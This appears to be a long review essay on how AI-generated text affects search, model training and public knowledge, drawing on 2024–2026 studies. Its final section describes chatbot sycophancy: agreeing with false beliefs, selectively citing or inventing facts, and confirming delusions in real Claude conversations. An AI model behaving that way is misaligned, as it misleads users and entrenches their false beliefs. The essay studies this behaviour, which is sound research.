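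Huang and colleagues think that retrievers learn a stylistic shortcut from the passages that people marked as relevant in the training data. In MS MARCO, these passages tend to be more fluent than the rest and to use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that has learned to favor this style will also favor AI text. Fluency can't fully explain the preference, because it had only a tiny correlation with the retrievers' scores. But in the retrievers' numerical representations of text, the difference between marked and other passages partly matched the difference between AI and human ones, which suggests that marked passages and AI text share other features too.

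To test the idea, the researchers trained new retrievers using wrong answers that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so right and wrong answers were about equally polished. On a scale where −1 means a complete preference for AI text and 0 means none, the average bias was −0.023, compared with −0.097 under a standard training method. These retrievers were also worse at finding the right passages, so a search company might not want them. A second method, which needs no retraining, subtracts the typical difference between AI and human text from the numbers that represent each passage. It removed between a third and nine tenths of the average bias in five retrievers.

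Source bias can shrink, disappear or reverse, depending on how developers train a retriever. It may matter less in commercial search, because search engines also rank pages by links and site reputation, and generated text is less common on well-connected sites. Source bias gives any errors in generated text a larger audience, but it doesn't by itself favour false statements, because the human-written and generated versions of each passage have the same meaning.

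### When generated pages fill the search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated how search changes as generated pages multiply. The researchers, who work for the South Korean internet company Naver, took 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each from Google. They then prompted a small model, GPT-5-nano, to write 20 articles per query as a specialist in search-engine optimisation. Each article combined a random selection of the ten pages and included keywords likely to help it rank.

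The researchers added these articles one at a time until generated pages made up 20 of the 30 pages for each query. At each stage, one system ranked the pages with BM25 and another with a language model. GPT-5-nano then answered the query from the top ten pages, and a stronger model compared its answer with a reference answer that people had checked.

| Generated share of all pages | Share of top ten (BM25) | Share of top ten (language model) | Correct answers (BM25) | Correct answers (language model) |
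|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

Generated pages made up 67% of the pool but filled about 80% of the top places. They also supplied 87% of the sources cited in the answers under BM25 and 82% under the language model. Yet the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

Accuracy held up because the generated pages contained the correct answer 66.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the originals. This makes sense because an article that combines several pages has several chances to include the right answer. So some of the generated pages' success in the rankings was probably deserved.

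The search results lost independent sources. All 20 generated articles came from the same ten pages, so they added no new evidence. If three writers research a date separately and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them rewrite the first one's article instead, that chance rises to 10%. A reader would see the same agreement among the three articles in both cases.

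The experiment doesn't isolate source bias. BM25, which only matches words and isn't trained on marked passages, also ranked the generated pages higher, probably because of their keywords. The simulation also leaves out links and site reputation. GPT-5-nano always worked from the original pages, so errors couldn't build up from one round of writing to the next.

When the researchers instead added pages with deliberately altered facts, the language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten. Search systems may therefore find it easier to filter out crude falsehoods than well-meant articles that repeat one another.

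### How models lose variety when they learn from models

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained over several generations on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues formalised the idea in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events disappear from such models, that the models' behaviour narrows and that the damage is irreversible.

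A model of people's heights shows how this happens. Take a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, which gives a variance of 100. (Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out the heights are.) Draw 100 heights at random from the curve, fit a new curve to them, throw the old one away and repeat. Each time,

expected new variance = old variance × (1 − 1/100)

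The 1% loss arises because the new curve's spread is measured around the average of its own 100 heights, which on the whole lies closer to those heights than the old curve's average does. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance would correct the 1% bias, but most runs would still lose much of their variety because random changes in the variance multiply from one generation to the next.

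Unusual heights become much rarer. On the original curve, about one person in 44 is taller than 190 cm. With 37% of the original variance and the same average, about one in 2,000 is. The average also drifts, typically by about 8 cm after 100 generations, because there are no new measurements to correct it. A language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, but it can lose rare facts and unusual opinions for a similar reason. If they don't appear in one generation's output, the next model can't learn them.

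The outcome changes greatly if each generation keeps some real data. The table gives the expected variance in the same example as a share of the original variance.

| What each new curve learns from | After 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heights from the previous curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 heights from the previous curve and 1 newly measured person | 68% | 66% |
| 90 heights from the previous curve and 10 newly measured people | 95% | 95% |
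| All earlier heights, including 100 real ones, plus 100 from the latest curve | 98% | 98% |

In the last row, the losses shrink quickly because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The first generation loses 1% of the variance, the second a quarter of 1%, the third a ninth of 1%, and the losses together stay below 1.7%.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that errors stay limited if synthetic data (training data that a model generated) is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models. Later work broadly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, but also cites several studies in which real data kept training stable. *The Deterministic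 Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

### Whether real training avoids collapse

Developers normally keep their old data rather than training only on the last model's output. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that training sets have grown from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. This growth looks more like the last row of the table than the first. But so much new web text is generated that the human-written share of newly collected data may keep falling. Real training runs are also too complicated for the bell-curve result to guarantee their safety.

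Some theorists are less optimistic about mixing real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* describes a proof of "strong model collapse" by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, even when as little as 0.1% of the total is synthetic. This is a limit on improvement and doesn't mean the model produces nonsense.

Researchers also define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as performing significantly worse than a model that learned from the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could collapse and still be better than its predecessor. This helps explain why some researchers call collapse nearly unavoidable while developers continue to use synthetic data successfully.

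Large-scale tests suggest that the effect of training on generated text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of decline at foreseeable scales when models trained on web text that another model had rephrased. Training on generated textbook-style material did produce patterns like those predicted by the theory of model collapse. This may be because a rephrased page keeps the facts and variety of the human original, while a generated textbook depends more on what its model has learned. The experiments covered only one round of training, so they can't show what happens after several.

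Checking synthetic data before training on it can also help. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a model generates many practice questions, software selects those that target the model's weaknesses, and a strong checker supplies the answers. The developers add these questions and answers to all the earlier data and retrain from the original base model rather than the latest version. Errors therefore have to get past the checker to enter the training data, and they can't build up inside the model from one round to the next.

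This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder with ordinary web text, since no program can confirm a claim such as when a village bakery opened. Developers could try to leave out generated pages, but detectors miss many of them, especially in languages other than English. They could also rely on web archives from before 2022, but those contain nothing about later events.

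A sudden collapse of leading models therefore seems unlikely as long as developers keep old data, add new human writing and check what they generate. A slow loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out. A model could lose thousands of minor facts without a noticeable drop in its average test score, because few test questions cover them.

However, keeping old data does not remove falsehoods. A training set that keeps every human-written page also keeps every paper that cites "Education governance and datafication".

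## When errors grow between a society and the AI it learns from

A paper that cites "Education governance and datafication" can mislead the people who read it and any AI that learns from it. The long-run effect depends largely on whether people and software remove such errors faster than they copy them.

In 2026, economists and computer scientists published several mathematical models of this race. The models leave out most of real life, and nobody has measured most of the quantities in them, but they show what would have to be true for errors to grow.

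### A race between copying and checking

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) describes a society that gets information from both people and an AI. In each round, people pass on what they have heard and check some of it. Developers then retrain the AI on what people now believe.

The two economists track the average error in society, E, and the error in the AI, q. They measure error by how far someone's beliefs, including their degrees of confidence, are from the facts. An error of zero means a perfect match, and overconfidence counts as error. The two numbers change as follows:

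new E = (1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ)E + μ(1 − κ)q]

new q = γq + (1 − γ)E

The other symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the AI's share of the information people take in.
- α is amplification, the factor by which resharing, repetition and ranking multiply errors that people pass to one another.
- δ is verification, the share of error that people remove in each round by checking or forgetting.
- κ is filtering, the share of the AI's error that someone removes before it reaches the public.
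- γ is the weight of the AI's earlier data in its training. The rest comes from society.

To see when errors grow, suppose that society and the AI both start with an error of 1. The AI's new error is γ + (1 − γ), which is still 1. Society's new error is

R = (1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)]

If this factor is below 1, society's error falls. The AI learns partly from society, so its error falls in the next round, and both errors keep shrinking towards zero. If the factor is above 1, both keep growing. Unequal starting errors don't change this, because when R is below 1, neither new error can exceed the larger of the two old ones.

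In an illustrative case, people remove a fifth of the error in each round (δ = 0.2), resharing multiplies human errors by 1.5 (α = 1.5), and 30% of information comes from AI (μ = 0.3). Without a filter, the factor is 0.8 × (1.05 + 0.3) = 1.08, and errors grow. A filter that removes half of the AI's error lowers the factor to 0.8 × (1.05 + 0.15) = 0.96, and errors die out.

The factor shows whether errors grow, but how fast they grow or shrink also depends on γ. If half of the AI's training weight is on its earlier data, errors grow by about 5.6% a round without the filter and shrink by about 3.2% with it.

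Society's error in the unfiltered example grows without limit only because the AI keeps learning from the people it has misled. If developers never retrained the AI, its error would stay fixed, and society's would level off at one and a half times that size.

### Why a larger AI share lowers the factor

Without any AI, the factor in this example would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so adding AI lowers it. The human network was already unstable because people multiplied errors faster than they removed them.

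| AI's share of information | Factor without a filter | Smallest filter that stops the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | No filter is enough |
| 10% | 1.16 | No filter is enough |
| 20% | 1.12 | 75% |
| 30% | 1.08 | 33% |
| 40% | 1.04 | 13% |
| 60% | 0.96 | No filter needed |

Bos and Bosi conclude instead that the more a society depends on AI, the more filtering it needs, provided that it would be stable without AI, meaning that α(1 − δ) is below 1. Their formula for the required filter does rise with μ in that case, but only where the filter it gives is negative. Such a society needs no filter, because without one the factor is a weighted average of α(1 − δ) and (1 − δ). Both are below 1, so the factor is too, whatever the AI's share. Where the equations give a positive filter, a larger AI share reduces the amount needed.

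This happens because α multiplies only the errors that people pass to one another. When someone asks an AI instead of a friend, the errors they pick up aren't amplified. The AI also adds no errors of its own in these equations, since its new error is an average of old ones.

Neither assumption fits the evidence well. Language models can make errors even if all their training text is true, and on X, misleading AI-generated posts got about 10% more reposts than other misleading posts. If resharing amplified the AI's errors as much as human ones, the unfiltered factor in the example would be 1.2 at every AI share, and a filter of one half would no longer be enough at 30%. If the AI kept adding errors, society's error would never disappear completely. In the filtered example with a factor of 0.96, if new mistakes kept the AI's error one unit above society's, society's error would settle at three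 units.

A growing share of AI-generated information could therefore help or harm, depending on how accurate AI answers are and how far they spread compared with what people tell one another.

AI could also weaken checking. In an extension of their model, Bos and Bosi let people choose how much to verify, and assume that they check less when AI content is more common or less accurate. Suppose α is 1.2 and people remove 20% of error in each round. Without AI, the factor is 0.96. With a 30% AI share it falls to 0.91, but if people then remove only 10% of error, it rises to 1.03. Errors that had been shrinking would then grow, even though the AI was no worse than the people it learned from. This danger seems more realistic than the one in the basic equations, because people rarely open the pages that AI answers cite.

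The pattern of contacts between people doesn't change the threshold in this model. But errors last longer in a society where people listen mainly to others like themselves, so such a society may need a stronger filter to keep errors low over a few years. Bos and Bosi also find that filtering what reaches the most influential platforms and accounts achieves more than spreading the same effort evenly.

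The equations are an approximation that works when beliefs are already close to the truth, so they can show whether small errors start to grow but not how large they would become.

### An AI that averages what people believe

Errors can also arise when the AI gives some people's evidence too much weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the DeGroot model, a standard model of social learning. Each person starts with some independent evidence about an unknown quantity, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them until everyone agrees.

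The best possible answer is the plain average of everyone's original evidence. The learning gap is the distance between that answer and the belief people finally agree on. There is usually a gap even without AI, because some people have more listeners than others.

The researchers add an AI that takes a weighted average of people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Its designers choose how much weight each group gets in training. They also choose how fast it updates, meaning how much of its previous output it replaces in each round.

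Suppose that 200 people in one group have evidence pointing to 60 on average, while 100 people in another have evidence pointing to 30. The best answer is 50. Any two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The AI gives everyone equal weight in training, but the small group relies on it for 90% of each new belief and the large group for only 10%. The researchers' formula then gives these results:

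| Situation | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| Fast AI, which replaces 90% of its output each round | 54.9 | 4.9 |
| Slow AI, which replaces 10% of its output each round | 52.1 | 2.1 |

The fast AI widens the gap because it follows current beliefs, which the large group already dominates, and passes them to a small group whose members have almost stopped listening to one another. The slow AI retains more of what people knew before they influenced one another.

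Fast updating isn't always harmful. If both groups relied on the AI for 30% of each new belief, the fast version would narrow the gap to 1.2. But designers can't know exactly who will rely on their system or how divided a society is, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would reduce the gap under every pattern of reliance and across a range of divisions. They proved that a range of such weights exists below a certain updating speed, but essentially none above it.

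That standard is demanding, because an AI fails it by making learning worse, or no better, in even one possible situation, and such an AI could still help in most of them. Giving the smaller group extra weight doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately divided, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and also does harm if they hardly mix.

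Slow updating also looks better in this model than it would in practice, because in the model nobody receives new evidence after the start and the truth never changes. A real AI that replaced a tenth of its output each year would soon be out of date.

The researchers then compared one global AI with two local aggregators, which could be specialised AI systems, local newspapers or professional bodies. Each group now has first-hand evidence about a different topic, such as its own health system or job market. Each local aggregator learns about one topic from the group with evidence on that topic, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Having these two aggregators always gives a smaller learning gap on both topics than having none. Replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global AI has to use the same training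 weights for both.

The local systems have a built-in advantage because someone has already matched each topic to the people who know about it. This matching is fairly easy for a local job market but much harder for a question such as whether a new drug is safe, where people may disagree about who the experts are.

### Knowledge collapse through cheap answers

In both of these models, people may end up believing something false. People can also lose knowledge without forming any false beliefs. Knowledge collapse occurs when a society's reliance on AI shrinks what it knows or can easily find. This differs from model collapse, which happens to AI models.

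Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) starts from the observation that language models tend to give answers near the centre of what people have written. In one of Peterson's examples, described by The Decoder, someone asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy". Someone who stops there won't learn about the other explanations, even though the answer isn't a hallucination.

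In Peterson's simulation, people choose between traditional ways of learning, which can turn up rare knowledge, and a cheaper AI-assisted way that mostly returns common knowledge. When AI content costs 20% less, public beliefs are 2.3 times as far from the truth as without the discount, because people collectively miss more of the less common knowledge.

This version of collapse happens only if AI answers are narrower than the alternatives and easier to get, and people underrate the knowledge they are missing. Someone who sees that an unusual source is valuable will make the effort to get it, and Peterson treats this as the main difference between people and AI models, which can't choose their training data. The first condition has some support, since Peter and colleagues found that AI assistants' answers covered a narrower range of topics than those of base models. Asking an AI is also usually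 quicker than going to a library. Whether people underrate rare knowledge enough to cause a collapse is an open question, and the figure of 2.3 applies only to the simulation.

### Knowledge collapse through lost effort

Another theory of collapse would apply even if every AI answer were excellent. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, which anyone can use, from knowledge of a particular case. The Stone Center, the MIT research centre that issued the paper, uses investing as an example in its summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). An investor needs to understand stocks and bonds in general, but also to know their own income, plans and tolerance for risk.

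People who solve a problem for themselves often learn something that is useful to others too. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and can also post an explanation. The programmer does the work mainly to fix the system, and the explanation is a by-product. If an AI fixes the bug, the programmer still has a working system but may have no explanation to post.

Relying on the AI is a sensible choice for each person. But as people put in less effort, they add less to general knowledge, while older knowledge loses its value as the world changes. In the worst case, general knowledge disappears, and people can no longer use the accurate advice they have about their own cases.

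The basic model needs several conditions for this to happen:

1. Knowledge of a particular case is useless without general knowledge.
2. AI supplies knowledge of particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge.
3. People cut their effort sharply when it brings them less benefit. Economists call such effort elastic.
4. The AI is accurate enough. At moderate accuracy, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge may keep it. Above a certain accuracy, it loses that knowledge wherever it starts.

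The third condition sets a precise limit on how fast the cost of effort can rise. Total collapse is possible only if doubling one's effort multiplies its cost by less than about 2.4. If a society with little general knowledge left loses half of it, the effort needed to prevent further losses falls to about a quarter of its earlier level. If doubling effort multiplies its cost by 2.3, people cut their effort to about 18% of its earlier level, which is less than they need, and the decline continues. If doubling effort quadruples its cost, as economists often assume, they cut it only to about 71%. General knowledge may still shrink then, but it can't vanish.

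The theory also implies that AI can be too accurate. More accurate AI helps people with today's decisions, but past some point the loss of general knowledge outweighs that benefit. The Stone Center describes a policy that follows from the model, which would temporarily ban AI agents while public knowledge recovers and then permanently cap their accuracy. Unlike greater accuracy, better ways of sharing what people discover always help in the model, and they make collapse less likely.

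### Objections to the theory of lost effort

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that relying on AI could drain a shared resource, but object to several parts of the model. Their most important objection is that the result depends on how elastic people's effort is, which nobody has measured. Doctors and engineers may keep learning out of professional duty, and many people out of curiosity, even when they no longer have to. Elasticity probably also differs between fields, so some kinds of knowledge could shrink while others grow.

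Kallel and El Louadi also reject the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins, and in an extension of their model they let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort. If that knowledge is an imperfect substitute for human learning, collapse can still occur, but some general knowledge survives.

Another objection is that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and share the solutions. If they did this on a large enough scale, the central mechanism would fail. Kallel and El Louadi add that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that a cap on accuracy is politically unrealistic. That history is a reason for caution about predictions, but neither it nor the difficulty of the remedy shows that the mechanism is wrong.

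Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for treating each generation as identical people who make the same choice and then disappear. Real generations overlap, and older people can pass on what they learned before AI arrived. This should at least slow a collapse, but it might not prevent one, because they will eventually die and the next generation of teachers will have learned with AI.

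### Fewer questions in public

The best evidence for the theory comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The study measured this fall against similar sites and places where ChatGPT was restricted, so a general slump in programming is a less likely cause. The decline has since continued.

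Wikipedia seems to show a similar pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

These findings support one step in the theory, that people contribute less in public when they can ask an AI in private, but they don't show that society knows less. Programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count them. That would still be a loss to anyone without access, but a smaller one than if nobody had worked out the answers. Some of the missing questions might also have added little. To test the theory, researchers would need to know whether fewer new solutions are reaching the people who need them.

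Studies of individuals don't settle the matter either. In a small experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who wrote essays with an AI often couldn't quote from them afterwards. When they later wrote without it, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi call this weak evidence, because the study was short and covered only essay writing. But workplace studies have found that AI helps people resolve customers' problems faster and write better. These workplace studies measured individual performance, so they can't show whether public knowledge is growing or shrinking.

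### Rogers' paradox

In the theory of lost effort, people stop learning because the AI is good. But an AI that depends on what people write should get worse when they stop learning, and that should lead some of them to start again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, November 2026) works out where this process ends.

Le uses a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so copying spreads. But copies go out of date when the world changes, and they are useful only while enough people are still learning for themselves. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than learners, and at that point the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

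In Le's version, people can find out a fact for themselves or ask an AI at almost no cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3. People who find out always get the right answer and gain 0.7. People who ask gain, on average, the AI's accuracy. While that is above 70%, more people ask, fewer write down anything they have checked, and the next AI gets worse. Below 70%, people return to finding out. The AI's accuracy therefore settles at 70%, or in general

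accuracy = 1 − cost of finding out

Everyone then gains 0.7, the same as they would without the AI. Better technology doesn't change this result. In a simulation where the AI gave the most common answer in its training text, accuracy still settled at 70%, but keeping it there took more human research.

Some people have to keep researching facts for themselves. If 5% of facts change between one AI release and the next, about 12% of the training text must come from these people. If AI writes 30% of the text directly, about 18% of people have to do research to supply that 12%. When AI writes more than about 88% of the text, asking the AI is no longer worthwhile.

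The paradox weakens when people differ in how hard they find research. If the effort it takes is spread evenly across people from 0 to 0.6, the AI's accuracy settles at 81% and the average gain is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. People who find research hard benefit, and those who find it easy are no worse off.

The paradox also disappears when checking takes little effort. Suppose people can ask the AI, give up 0.05 of their gain to check its answer, and do their own research only when the answer is wrong. The average gain rises to about 0.93, and people have no reason to return to unchecked answers on a large scale. Le cites a 2026 simulation by Collins and colleagues that found a similar result when people could override the AI after it had failed.

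This agrees with Bos and Bosi's equations, in which more verification always reduces the growth of error. It also suggests that links to sources are useful only if readers can quickly confirm the answer on the linked page. A citation to a long page that doesn't contain the claim makes checking take more effort.

Le tested part of the theory on a small language model, OPT-125m, using 2,000 fictional people who each lived in a city. In one test, 40% of them moved between one generation of the model and the next. Only 30% of each generation's training text was current, and the rest came from the previous model. The model gave an outdated city for 8% of people when every generation started again from the original model, and for 21% when each generation continued from the last one. Models trained only on current text gave an outdated city for at most 3% of people.

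Each outdated answer had once been true, so a filter for invented facts would miss it. The experiment supports Le's account of how copied knowledge goes stale, but it involved no human users, and Le acknowledges that the predictions about human behavior are untested. Those predictions assume that people notice when an AI becomes unreliable and change their habits. If people seldom catch its errors, they may keep using the AI even after its accuracy falls below 70%, which would leave them worse off than Rogers' paradox predicts.

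### What researchers have measured

For most of the quantities in these models, researchers have at best measured something loosely related.

| Quantity | Closest available measurement |
|---|---|
| AI's share of the information people take in (μ) | AI's share of web pages, about 24% in August 2026 |
| Amplification of errors by resharing (α) | Reposts of misleading posts on X |
| Share of error that people remove (δ) | How often people open the sources of AI answers |
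| Share of AI error that filters remove (κ) | None on a comparable scale |
| How fast AI follows public beliefs, and how much each group relies on it | None for either in the form the model needs |
| How sharply people cut their effort to learn | The fall in questions on Stack Overflow |
| Costs of finding out and of checking | None in the form the model needs |
| How well AI copies facts, and how fast they go stale | Le's tests with small models and invented facts |

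*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a feedback loop between human thinking, data quality and AI ability. Depending on the settings, all three improve, all three level off, or human thinking and data quality decline while AI ability settles at a level with little variety. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate these outcomes and say they haven't validated the model against real data.

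Kallel and El Louadi think field data could fill some of the gaps by showing how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves and how fast general knowledge goes out of date. It would be harder to measure how much each person's effort adds to public knowledge.

Rough estimates may not be enough, because small differences can reverse the result. In the first example from Bos and Bosi's equations, errors grow if people remove 20% of them in each round and die out if people remove 26%.

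## How chatbot conversations strengthen a user's false beliefs

People usually give up a mistaken belief because someone disagrees with them or they come across evidence against it. A chatbot that agrees with them provides neither, and it may give them new reasons to hold the belief. Because the conversation is private, nobody else can correct what it says.

Such agreement is sycophancy when it makes a response less accurate. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes between sycophancy about facts, reasoning and feelings. A chatbot is sycophantic about facts if it agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It is sycophantic about reasoning if it replies "you're probably right" to a student who has failed one exam and concluded that their whole future is ruined.

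### Why training on approval can reward agreement

Developers can end up with a sycophantic chatbot without wanting one. In a common form of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

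Training can turn this slight preference into a large change in behaviour, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show. In their idealised version of the method,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model would agree with it 30% of the time and correct it 70% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons then gives agreement a reward ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher than correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β. With β = 5, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. With β = 10, it agrees 76% of the time, even though raters still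 prefer agreement in only 55% of comparisons.

Under the same formula, a model becomes less sycophantic if raters prefer corrections. Its behaviour changes little if the base model almost never agrees with the false belief, because there is hardly any agreement to multiply. Chatbots should therefore be more reliable about the capital of Australia than about whether a user's boss dislikes them. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that the size of this bias predicted how the chatbot's behaviour would shift. This shift can occur even if the model has not learned to manipulate people for approval.

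### How a conversation builds on its own claims

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A woman might tell a chatbot that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked in, and wonder whether they want her out. The chatbot replies that her instinct makes sense. She then asks how to protect herself from colleagues who want her out. Her guess is now a premise of the question, so a direct answer will also rely on it. A week later, she may remember the advice as confirmation from a neutral outsider.

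The chatbot can mislead her even if everything it tells her is true. Suppose she starts with even odds, a 50% chance that her suspicion is right. The chatbot points out five signs in its favour, each 1.5 times likelier if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each independent sign:

odds = 1 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or a probability of about 88%

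That is the right answer if the five signs are a fair sample of the evidence. But suppose the chatbot left out four equally strong signs against the suspicion that were also in her account. Each would divide the odds by 1.5, so all nine signs together give odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. The omission accounts for 28 of the 38 percentage points she gained. If the chatbot would have found five supporting signs whether or not the suspicion was true, they should not change her estimate at all.

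### Whether knowing about the bias protects the user

A user could correct for a chatbot's bias if she knew how much evidence it had left out, but users rarely know this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user in this position.

The user starts out 50% sure of each of two answers to a question, one true and one false. In each round, they voice one of the two. For example, if they are 70% sure of the false answer, they voice it 70% of the time. The chatbot has two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact is 1.5 times as likely to point to the true answer as to the false one. An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random, while a sycophantic one mentions, or invents, whatever best supports what the user has just said. The researchers call it a "catastrophic delusional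 spiral" if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

If the user wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, even a little sycophancy makes spirals into false belief more common. When every reply is sycophantic and the chatbot may invent facts, half of all users end up in one. Limiting the chatbot to true facts makes spirals less common but doesn't prevent them, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. When a user voices the false answer, an impartial chatbot mentions a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the false answer, which is 64% of the time. With the researchers' settings, this selection alone leads about 15% of users into a spiral, compared with under 1% when the chatbot is impartial.

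Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. Spirals become much rarer for this user, especially with a very sycophantic chatbot, because they soon notice the pattern and stop learning from the chatbot. Occasional sycophancy is harder to notice and still raises the risk. Selectively presented true facts are also more dangerous to this user than false claims, probably because selection is harder to detect.

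The remaining risk is small for an ideal reasoner whose assumptions about the chatbot are right. They can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they thought possible. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so this could still affect many of them. Real users are also less careful than ideal reasoners. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others liked it.

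### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how one-sided examples affect people. In their theory, a sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the user's current guess were right. They prove that if rational users don't know the examples are chosen this way, their beliefs, averaged over many users, move no closer to the truth. Yet each user grows more confident in their initial guess.

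In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people first think of something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another set. The researchers varied the model's instructions for choosing these sets between groups, and in one group they gave it none.

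| How the chatbot chose its sets | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Someone who guessed "increases by two" and then saw 8-10-12 received a valid example but learned almost nothing from it. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong guesses.

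More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which may have affected its results. The task was also abstract and had no stakes. People hold political and personal beliefs more firmly than guesses about numbers, so a few examples might move them less.

### What real conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of distorted beliefs in a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for "reality distortion potential", meaning how far the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.

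The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Rating | Typical behaviour by the chatbot | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Leaves a minor error uncorrected | About 1 in 60 conversations |
| Moderate | Supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | About 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or presents invented information as fact | About 1 in 1,300 |

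In a check on 50 conversations, the model's ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The check covered several kinds of rating, not only reality distortion. The table is therefore a rough guide, and it applies only to Claude. If the severe rate held for a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 a day would be severe.

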